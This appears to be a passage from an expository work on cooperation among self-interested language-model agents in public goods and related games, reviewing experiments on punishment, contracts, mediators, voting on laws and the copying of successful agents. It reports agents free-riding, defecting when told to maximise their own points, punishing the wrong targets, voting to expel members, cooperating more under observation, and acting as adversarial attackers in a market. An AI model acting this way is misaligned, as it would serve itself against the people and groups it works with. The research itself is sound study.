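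The assumption of independent accidents may also fail. An outage can make every agent miss a contribution at once, and copies of one model may make the same mistake. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if accidents are independent only between clusters of K agents, KC replaces C in their limit. If a single cluster covers the whole group, the limit no longer depends on group size, so the theorem gives no reason to expect larger groups to do worse.

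### Ten language-model agents in public and in private

These theorems concern agents that calculate their own advantage, and language models may react to being observed for other reasons. Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested this with groups of ten in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026). Each agent started with 10 tokens and could contribute any share of its current wealth in each of ten rounds. The game tripled the contributions and divided them equally. In public groups, agents saw what each member had contributed, while in anonymous groups they saw only the average.

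The researchers also replaced none, one or two of the ten agents with programs that always contributed everything. They told some groups that the game would last ten rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely. They ran every combination three times with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all of which are now old models, for 108 sessions in total.

Contributions typically started at about 55 per cent of wealth. In the baseline groups, which used DeepSeek-V3 and were anonymous with no fixed contributors, they fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. Making contributions public offset this decline completely, and adding one fixed contributor offset nearly all of it. With two fixed contributors, contributions rose over time. GPT-4.1's contributions started highest but fell fastest when there were no fixed contributors, while Gemini tended to contribute more as the game went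 on.

The game had no targeted penalties, so they can't explain the effect of publicity. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to social pressure, and suggest that GPT-4.1 in particular cooperated under observation because its training rewarded behaviour that people approve of. They didn't test this explanation separately.

The effect of the fixed contributors is harder to interpret, because wealth carried over between rounds. An agent that contributes a token immediately loses 0.7 tokens but leaves the other nine with more to contribute later. If they keep contributing 55 per cent of their wealth, the giver gets back another 1.3 tokens over the next two rounds. Contributing can therefore be profitable for a selfish agent until the game is almost over, and more so with partners that reinvest everything, so some of the increase may be sound investment.

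Hu and colleagues also conclude that fixed contributors encouraged the other agents to free-ride, but the two effects they report don't show that the agents became less willing to contribute. With two fixed contributors in the group, agents underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 points more than in the baseline, and gave about 4 points less relative to their own estimates. Each agent's partners include the two fixed contributors, which are programs that give 100 per cent. If all eight language-model agents give 59 per cent, each is already 9 points below the average of its partners, and the two effects together come to no more than that.

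In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine "new strangers" and kept only a summary of its beliefs. Past experience with fixed contributors made no overall difference to how much agents gave. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little, except after public games with two fixed contributors. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. A self-interested agent would also stop contributing in a one-off game.

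## Punishment, reputation, mediators and contracts

Monitoring can identify defectors, but they lose nothing unless someone acts on the information. The other members can punish a defector at a loss to themselves, or refuse to cooperate with it later. They can also hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign a contract that fixes payments in advance. These arrangements differ in who bears the burden of enforcement and how much power the enforcer needs.

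### Costly punishment and the second dilemma

Suppose an agent can pay 1 token to take 3 from another agent. In the public goods game with four agents and k = 2, a defector gains 0.5, so any penalty above 0.5 makes defecting unprofitable. A penalty just above 0.5 costs the punisher about 0.17. If the defector then contributes in the next round, the punisher gains 0.5, more than the penalty cost. But the other two contributors also gain 0.5 each without paying anything, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Economists call this problem second-order free-riding.

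The dilemma is harsher in large groups. With 64 agents and k = 2, the penalty has to exceed 0.97, and imposing it lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.32. If the defector resumes contributing, the punisher gains only 0.03 per round, so the defector would have to contribute for eleven more rounds before the punisher recovered its loss. Punishing agents that fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because that also lowers the punisher's payoff.

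Boyd, Gintis and colleagues built their 2003 model of altruistic punishment on the fact that punishers earn less than other contributors only when there is someone to punish, whereas contributors earn less than defectors however many defectors there are. Accidental failures to contribute keep the punishers' disadvantage from disappearing entirely. If 1 per cent of contributions fail in the group of 64, a lone punisher that penalises every failure loses about 0.2 per round indefinitely.

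People often pay to punish free-riders. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let group members pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Many punished free-riders, and contributions rose well above their level without punishment. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Most avoided sanctions at first, but about 93 per cent had joined the sanctioning group by the final rounds.

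Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations. In the cases that lasted, individual rule-breakers faced graduated penalties, which were light for a first offence and heavier for serious or repeated ones. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, and most people bound by the rules could take part in changing them.

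Graduated penalties suit groups whose members sometimes fail by accident. An agent that misses 1 per cent of its contributions has only about a one in 9,000 chance of missing three in ten rounds, so a heavy penalty for the third miss would almost never fall on an honest agent. But agents could profitably defect twice in every ten rounds unless the lighter penalties for the first two misses cancelled the gain, or other users responded to the warning in some other way.

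### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for language models. In every round, each of seven copies of a model chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its own group's pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it among that group's members. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend up to 20 additional tokens on one another. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if no one contributed anything, provided nobody punished.

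If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 15.4. The other six can more than cancel this gain by spending one punishment token each. They would need to spend 16 reward tokens in total to compensate an agent for contributing everything.

The results below use models from 2024 and early 2025. A free-rider is an agent that contributed at most 5 tokens in a round.

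| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 study) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
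| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, listed in the last five rows, contributed less than the others, but their behavior varied. The o1-mini agents left the group that had sanctions and gradually stopped contributing. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly stuck to a fixed contribution of around 10 tokens. The other two reasoning models swung between cooperating and defecting, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

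Higher contributions did not always bring higher earnings. Llama's agents contributed enough to earn about 51 tokens each per round without punishment, but they earned 46.8. GPT-4o's agents contributed less, never punished, and earned 48.1. In the single run of o3-mini at its high setting, agents earned only 37 tokens, less than they would have earned if none had contributed or punished. Rewards move tokens between agents, whereas each punishment token destroys four in total.

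The experiment doesn't show that sanctions caused the high contributions. Agents could always choose either group, and models inclined to contribute may also have been inclined to join the group with sanctions. The prompts also didn't state a goal, so each model had to infer whether to aim for its own payoff or the group's. Some of the difference between reasoning models and other models may therefore come from how they interpreted the task.

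### Punishment without a gain

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared the same models with and without punishment. Groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In the version with punishment, an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member after seeing everyone's contributions. An agent gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, so five punishment tokens were enough to make keeping them unprofitable.

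In the human studies that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised average final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. With the language models, it lowered them at all six model sizes, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's average, for example, fell from 15.6 to 13.6.

Part of the reason may be that agents often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. At two of those sizes, this happened even in the first round, when there was nothing to retaliate for. Only agents using the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, clearly targeted low contributors. The pattern also changed with the wording of the prompt, and Teo calls for replication. The program that read the agents' answers counted uninterpretable ones as zero punishment, so the true amount may have been higher.

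Even well-aimed penalties change little if agents don't adjust to them. In Teo's games without punishment, the models' average contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds at every model size, whereas people's contributions fell. Punishment also had less room to raise the models' contributions, because they were still contributing 8 to 16 tokens in the final round without it.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose their group, and most of the successful groups relied on rewards, which Teo's agents didn't have. They also used larger models, but had no condition in which sanctions were unavailable. Teo's study, a working draft, included this control but tested only one family of models. Neither study shows that language-model agents can use punishment to turn free-riders into contributors.

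### How a contract removes the gain from defecting

A promise to contribute leaves the payoffs as they were, so in a single round an agent still does better by breaking it. A binding contract changes the payoffs. Suppose the four agents in the example with k = 2 agree that anyone who keeps its unit must pay 0.6, which the other three share equally. The payoffs to any one agent are then:

| Contributors among the other three | It contributes | It defects |
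|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Contributing is now better by 0.1 in every row. If everyone contributes, nobody is fined. The fine only has to exceed 1 − k/n, so a fine of one unit is enough in a group of any size.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove the same point for games in general, using a contract under which every other player pays each cooperator M. In the public goods game, contributing is always better if (n − 1)M exceeds 1 − k/n. For each other agent that contributes, an agent then pays slightly more than a fraction q* of what it gains from that contribution. An agent that has signed the contract must make these payments, whereas it could leave voluntary ones to the others.

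The contract works only if someone can establish who contributed and collect from any agent that refuses to pay. Collection is easier if each agent deposits 0.6 before the round and gets it back if it contributes. The agents then have to trust whoever holds the deposits, and each principal has to let its agent commit real money.

Getting everyone to sign can be harder. If three agents sign and the contract takes effect without the fourth, the fourth earns 2.5 while the signers earn 1.5 each, so every agent would rather be the one that doesn't sign. A contract that takes effect only if all four sign removes this temptation, because an agent that refuses earns 1 instead of 2. But then any one agent can block it. If each agent independently has a 99 per cent chance of signing, a group of 64 reaches agreement only 53 per cent of the time.

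A *mediator* is a third party, possibly a program, that acts for the agents that delegate to it, under a rule they all know. It can produce cooperation without payments, so nobody has to collect a fine. In the four-agent game, the rule could be to contribute for everyone if all four delegate, and otherwise to keep the units of those that did. An agent that stays out then earns at most 1, compared with 2 if it delegates. However, each principal has to let the mediator decide for its agent, and cooperation ends for all if one agent stays out.

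### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators alongside repetition and reputation. They used six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points, and every combination of models played together. There were four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing.
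- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. At equal prices, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither cooperates.
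- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep or contribute one unit, with k = 1.5.

Under repetition, the same agents met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met new partners each round and saw how those partners had recently behaved. A fuller version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract. The experiment's software carried out the results without error or cost.

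All four mechanisms can provably sustain cooperation among self-interested players, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains stable, so the proof doesn't predict what the models will do.

The table shows how much of the possible payoff gain from cooperation the agents obtained, not how often they cooperated. Zero is what they would have earned if all had defected, and 100 per cent is what they would have earned if all had cooperated. For the selection columns, the researchers simulated users who moved towards models that earned more.

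| Mechanism | Four dilemmas, equal mix of models | Four dilemmas, after selection | Public goods game, equal mix | Public goods game, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' records | 32% | not calculated | 17% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not calculated | 10% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
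| Contract | 80% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' earlier experiment, models without reasoning cooperated well. The later experiment used newer models, which were told to maximise their own points, so it's unclear which change mattered more.

Contracts were the only mechanism that did as well in the three-player public goods game as in the dilemmas overall. Repetition's result fell the most, from 77 per cent in the two-player prisoner's dilemma to 33 per cent in the public goods game. Agents in the larger game can't withhold a contribution from only the defector. Mediators may have done worse because one player that doesn't delegate can stop cooperation for the other two. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and GPT-4o sometimes randomised to "stay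 unpredictable" even after recognising that delegating was better.

The models earned less when an agent's record also showed whom it had been facing, although in theory this information should make reputation work better. An agent that refuses to help a known defector has done nothing wrong, but others cannot tell that the refusal was justified if they see only that the agent defected. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. Good behaviour thus did little to improve how an agent was treated, and reputation depends on that incentive.

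In dilemmas without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and lowered payoffs further. Selection had the opposite effect under repetition, mediators and contracts, where models that failed to use the mechanism earned less and lost users. The researchers didn't calculate a result for reputation, because their method needs separate scores for each pairing of models. Their simulation only moved users among six fixed models, so it doesn't show how the mechanisms would fare against a new model built to exploit them.

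An agreement can raise the group's total while leaving one member worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Both averages are uncertain, but they show why a principal might want to limit which contracts its agent can sign.

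### Rules that agents write and vote on

In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediators applied to a single short game. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents write lasting laws for the GovSim fishery. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a month, and if its catch and savings fall short, it starves and leaves the game permanently. Agents propose laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel members. The software tests each law and shows the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority votes for the law, the software applies it every month from then on.

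Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without lawmaking. A run counted as a success if it lasted twelve months and nobody starved. Expelling a member did not count as a failure.

| Conditions at the lake | What it can sustain (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 a month | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
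| Severe scarcity | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, or 9 more successes in 40 runs. Among the matched pairs, 12 succeeded only with laws and 3 only without. If laws had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.035). After correction for the study's six comparisons, p rises to 0.21, so the improvement is promising but not established.

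Under severe scarcity, the lake could still feed four agents, but expelling the fifth required a majority vote. Across all three conditions, laws whose preview named someone to be expelled made up 17 per cent of proposals. Only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. Of the 118 such laws proposed under severe scarcity, 91 would have expelled at least two agents, which was more than necessary, and only one of those 91 passed.

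Rehm tested three changes to lawmaking under severe scarcity. Letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, always by reducing the number of members. A treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5 per cent, but all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successes. The treasury could cover the lake's 7-unit monthly shortfall for fourteen months, although agents still had to pass a law to distribute it. Letting one agent enact laws unilaterally raised the success rate only to 15 per cent, which was not a statistically clear improvement.

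Agents' votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and varied when it would take effect. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an immediate victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no one. Showing them the full program code didn't eliminate the difference.

In a separate test under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, while adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. If the agents had different principals, each would have reason to add the sentence about self-interest.

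These expulsions were mostly a way to reduce demand, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would vote to penalise someone for overfishing. But when Rehm told agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposed law provided, approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The models therefore took some account of procedure, which matters if a group wants its members to support graduated sanctions.

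### A marketplace with hostile agents

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested mechanisms against agents that try to undermine them. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and need the other two. A unit costs 1 to produce and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. Agents barter with their neighbours and can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing in return. Each agent's prompt says that its only goal is to maximise its own benefit and that it has no obligation to cooperate.

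One study compared communication alone with seven added mechanisms, including public reputation scores, contracts, a mediator, costly sanctions and a top-down regulator. Over 200 rounds, the researchers introduced up to 16 scripted troublemakers. Mediation performed best. They then replaced the scripts with language-model attackers and improved the attackers' prompts over six versions. The most effective version reduced honest agents' benefit by 13.3 per cent, but trading continued.

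A barter market is a favourable setting for mediators. The mediator can complete both halves of a trade at once, so neither side can take the goods without giving something in return. It can also cancel one bad trade without harming anyone else, whereas a mediator that stops contributing to a public good because one agent stayed out harms every member. The simulation software ran the mediator, so the mediator couldn't favour a client, make mistakes or take a bribe.

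In the example of the shared online service, the provider could play this role. Besides logging requests, it can slow down a heavy user or keep that user's deposit. It could also charge more when the service is crowded, so that each assistant would pay for some of the delay it causes others. But users would depend on the provider to set fair limits, and a provider that earns more from heavy use may have little reason to discourage it.

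The four firms that share the work of checking a software library have no such provider. They would have to appoint an enforcer, give it access to their agents' logs and let it hold deposits. They would also have to define what counts as a careful check. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that when contracts can't cover every contingency, no mechanism can fully align self-interested behaviour with the best outcome for the group. For example, an agent could run every check the contract lists and still ignore a suspicious result that the contract doesn't mention.

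## Copying successful agents, and agents that are copies of one another

Penalties and contracts change what an agent gains by defecting. Under payoff-biased copying, users instead replace their agents with ones that earn more, which usually spreads defection. When many users pick the same model, their agents are *copies*, or running instances of one model, and tend to decide alike. Decision theorists disagree about whether being copies gives agents a reason to cooperate.

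### How copying spreads defection

Researchers often model copying with the *Fermi rule*. A user compares results with another user picked at random and adopts the other's agent with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is what the other user's agent earned minus what the user's own agent earned. β sets how strongly users respond to this gap. If β is zero, they copy half the time regardless of earnings. At moderate values, they sometimes adopt a worse agent, as real users might after a lucky result. If β is very large, they always copy an agent that earned more and never one that earned less. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of such models, traces the formula to statistical mechanics, where β corresponds to an inverse temperature.

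If each agent always contributes or always defects, and groups form at random, contributors and defectors have the same number of contributing partners on average. A defector therefore earns 1 − k/n more than a contributor on average, which is 0.5 with four agents and k = 2. At β = 1, a user who compares their contributing agent with a defector switches with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62 per cent. A user who compares their defecting agent with a contributor switches with probability 38 per cent.

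If half of a large population contributes, a quarter of all users have a contributor and compare it with a defector, and another quarter do the reverse. After everyone has made one comparison, the share of contributors falls by a quarter of the difference between 62 and 38 per cent, or about 6 percentage points. Larger groups lose their contributors faster:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
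| Defector's average advantage | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Chance of switching from contributor to defector | 62% | 72% |
| Chance of switching from defector to contributor | 38% | 28% |
| Contributors after one comparison each, starting from 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Comparisons until fewer than 1% contribute | 18 | 9 |

Copying is even harsher when users compare agents within a single group, because the gap is then a full unit, whatever k is. More generally, *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) states that if one action's payoff always equals the other's plus a fixed term, parameters outside that term don't affect copying under the Fermi rule.

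Within one group, copying can spread defection even where there is no dilemma. With four agents and k = 5, an agent gains 0.25 by contributing, no matter what the others do. An independent learner would discover this from its own rewards. But users who compare their agents with others in the group would see defectors earning one unit more than contributors, and switch to defecting agents.

### Assortment and selection between groups

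Contributors can earn more than defectors if they meet one another often enough. *Assortment* is the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than chance would have it. It can be measured by taking the probability that a contributor's partner contributes and subtracting the probability that a defector's partner does. If the difference is r, a contributor has r(n − 1) more contributing partners than a defector, and each of them is worth k/n. Contributing earns more when

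r(n − 1)k/n > 1 − k/n

which means that r must exceed q*. Hamilton's rule is the biological version, with relatedness as the source of assortment.

Grouping helps contributors only if groups differ by more than they would by chance. Suppose that half of all agents contribute, and that half of the groups of four have three contributors while the other half have one. Then r is zero, even though some groups have more contributors than others. For contributors and defectors alike, an average of half the other group members contribute, so defectors still earn 0.5 more.

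Suppose that a quarter of the groups consist entirely of contributors, a quarter entirely of defectors, and the rest are evenly split. Random mixing would produce only one all-contributor group in 16. A contributor's partner now contributes two-thirds of the time and a defector's partner one-third of the time, so r is 1/3, which equals q*. Contributors earn 2 in the uniform groups and 1 in the split ones. Defectors earn 1 in the uniform groups and 2 in the split ones. Both average 1.5, so copying favours neither.

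Selection between groups can produce such differences. Suppose each group belongs to one company, and a company whose agents do badly replaces them all with agents set up like those of a more successful company. Each group is then uniform, and r is 1. Agents in contributing groups earn 2 and those in defecting groups earn 1. At β = 1, a company with defecting agents has a 73 per cent chance of switching when it compares itself with a company whose agents contribute.

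Copying inside the groups works against this. If one agent in a contributing group defects, it earns one unit more than its neighbours, and a contributor that compares its earnings with the defector's also switches to defecting with probability 73 per cent. Contributing survives only if whole groups copy one another often enough to offset the losses inside them, or if something keeps each group uniform.

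*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) summarises an argument from theories of human culture that sanctioning can spread within a group through conformity, and then across groups because others copy the more successful groups. Because conformity means following the majority, it removes occasional defectors from a cooperative group, but it would also remove occasional cooperators from a group of defectors. Agents that can choose their partners may create assortment without selection between groups.

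### When strategies are conditional

Conditional strategies can direct cooperation towards cooperators even if partners meet at random. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, examined this for pairs by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompt styles. The researchers turned the strategies into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. In their model of selection, a player chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff replaces a random player with a clone of itself.

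In these matches, mutual cooperation paid 3 points per round and mutual defection paid 1. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 against one another and 1.55 against aggressive ones. The aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against cooperative ones and 1.81 against one another. In a population with only these two attitudes, cooperative strategies therefore earn more, and copying would favour them, once they make up about 22 per cent of opponents. The threshold for Claude's strategies is about 9 per cent.

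After the models criticised and revised their strategies, the cooperative strategies earned more against both cooperative and aggressive opponents. Copying successful agents would then favour cooperative strategies, whatever share of the population started with them. But these results depend on retaliation affecting only the defector, which is the case in pairs but not in larger groups.

### Ten generations of a donor game

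An early experiment applied selection to language-model agents. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed pairs. One agent in each pair could give away any part of its units, and the other received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so nobody could repay a partner directly. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in its previous turn as donor, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

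At the end of the game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and final scores as advice, and each wrote its own strategy. The researchers repeated this for ten generations. They ran the experiment five times with each of three models, and all 12 agents in a run used the same model.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although only three of its five runs succeeded. It fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend, and several of its runs improved before cooperation collapsed. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the two failures with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need a minimum of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

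Cooperation can spread in this game because donors can give more to those who have been generous. In the standard theory, helping only recipients with a good record stops plain free-riders from spreading if the probability that donors know the record exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit, which is one half when donations are doubled. Agents that help everyone can still undermine this rule, because they let free-riders return. Claude improved less when the researchers shortened the record from three steps to one.

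In another version, a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents used this option in only 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer. Gemini's agents used it in 14 per cent and became much poorer.

### Selection or drift in the rewriting

We can't tell from the donor game whether selection caused these changes. New agents rewrote the advice they received, and the rewriting itself may have made them more or less generous. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the best Claude run, and often less generous in the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility and said that testing it would require further experiments.

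In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection and show how a control can address it. Their 20 agents were all instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and received a fixed payment. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents.

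The control kept the rewriting but removed selection. The researchers deleted two random agents per round and rewrote the prompts of random survivors. They ran each version ten times:

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

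With random removal, accuracy rose about half as much as with fines. After correction for multiple tests, this rise could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the researchers can't rule out that the rewriting itself favoured more elaborate prompts. Accuracy ended clearly higher with fines than with random removal, so selection had an effect there. The evidence for an effect of selection is strongest with the charges, where both measures moved in the opposite direction from the control.

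Arithmetic isn't a cooperation problem, so we can't infer from the experiment how much of Claude's growing generosity came from rewriting. A donor game with randomly chosen survivors would help answer that question. It would also have to account for the scores that accompany the advice, because a model that sees them can favour the best strategies even without selection between generations.

The market with token charges also shows that selection can change a trait that nobody rewards or penalises. Accuracy had no price, but accurate answers took more tokens, so accuracy fell along with token use. This happened even though the agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback. If contributing takes tokens, users who choose agents for their low bills could likewise select against contributing. In the example of four firms that share a software library, the cheapest agent may be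 the one that checks least, even if its user never wanted it to free-ride.

### Copying, punishment and voting together

Gupta and colleagues built a simulated fishery that combines several of the mechanisms discussed so far. Each agent chooses how much effort to spend fishing, and its catch is proportional to its effort and the remaining stock. Each agent also consumes a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings run out. Agents can pay to penalise others, and at the end of each round they propose and vote on a norm for fishing. They must learn from experience how their choices affect their earnings.

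In one version, the agents are simple programs that use the Fermi rule to copy a more successful agent's effort, readiness to monitor others and preferred catch limit, with small random changes. When the researchers switched punishment off at round 15, these populations depleted the fish stock faster. Populations that started with restrained agents lasted longest when fish regrew slowly. When fish regrew quickly, a mixture of restrained and greedy agents did best, which the researchers attribute to the wider range of behaviour to copy.

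The language-model agents saw how some of the others had fared and decided for themselves what to do, rather than literally copying strategies. In runs of at most 50 rounds, the researchers removed the information about peers' success, the vote, or both. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with only the information about peers' success, and 27.1 with only the vote.

Voting helped much more than learning from successful peers. Among agents that started with selfish norms, groups with voting alone lasted 38.2 rounds and sometimes did better than groups with both voting and peer learning. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners. This would fit the theory of copying, because an agent that overfishes earns more than its neighbours until the stock fails. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted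 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the others.

Survival time is an imperfect measure of restraint here because a run ended when the stock collapsed or when the first agent starved, and some groups starved because they fished too little. These comparisons didn't remove punishment, so they don't show whether language-model agents needed it.

### When the other agents are copies

Selection can fill a population with near-copies. In eight of Pilgrim and colleagues' ten runs with token charges, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founding prompt. Users can produce the same result more directly if they all choose from the few best models.

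Suppose an agent knows that each co-player is more likely to contribute if the agent does. Let ρ be the probability that a co-player contributes if the agent does, minus the probability that it contributes if the agent doesn't. By contributing, the agent can expect ρ(n − 1) more contributions from the others, each worth k/n to it. These cover the cost of contributing if ρ is at least q*.

The formula is the same as for assortment, but it applies to a decision. Assortment determines which agents earn more even if none of them thinks about it, whereas the correlation between copies leads to cooperation only if the agents take it into account or cooperate for some other reason.

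If some co-players are exact copies that always decide alike and the rest are unrelated, an agent breaks even by contributing when n/k − 1 of its co-players are copies. With k = 2, that is one of the three others in a group of four, and 31 of the 63 others in a group of 64. But defectors also benefit from the contributions. If 32 copies contribute in the group of 64 and the other 32 agents defect, each copy earns 1, the same as if nobody had contributed, while each defector earns 2, so users who compare results would abandon the contributing model.

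Two agents can agree often without their decisions being correlated in this sense. If each contributes 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they make the same choice in 90.5 per cent of rounds, but ρ is zero because neither agent's choice carries information about the other's. Requests were almost uncorrelated in Mori and Johnson's groups with a single personality, which shows that instances with the same prompt need not make strongly correlated decisions.

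### Evidence and cause

Even a perfect correlation may not be a reason to contribute, though it is one under *evidential decision theory*, where an agent should judge each act by what it would expect on learning that it had chosen that act. Suppose an agent plays the four-player game with three exact copies of itself, all deciding at the same time. Its choice is evidence that the copies choose the same, so it expects 2 if it contributes and 1 if it keeps its unit, and it should therefore contribute.

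Under *causal decision theory*, the agent considers only what its act causes. Its contribution doesn't cause the copies to contribute. Whatever they do, the agent ends up with half a unit more by not contributing, so it shouldn't contribute.

Evidential and causal theorists accept the same payoffs and correlation, but disagree about whether an agent should act on the correlation when it can't influence the other decisions. Evidential theorists can point out that copies who follow their advice earn 2 each, while copies who follow causal theory earn 1. Causal theorists reply that each copy earning 1 did the best it could given what the others were doing, and would have earned less by contributing. If the other three decisions were already in a sealed file, the causal theorist would consider the matter settled, because contributing can't change those decisions. The evidential theorist would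 still treat the agent's own choice as the best sign of what the file contains.

*Functional decision theory*, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats the choices of exact copies as logically linked because the same calculation produces them. On this view, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the calculation's output everywhere it runs.

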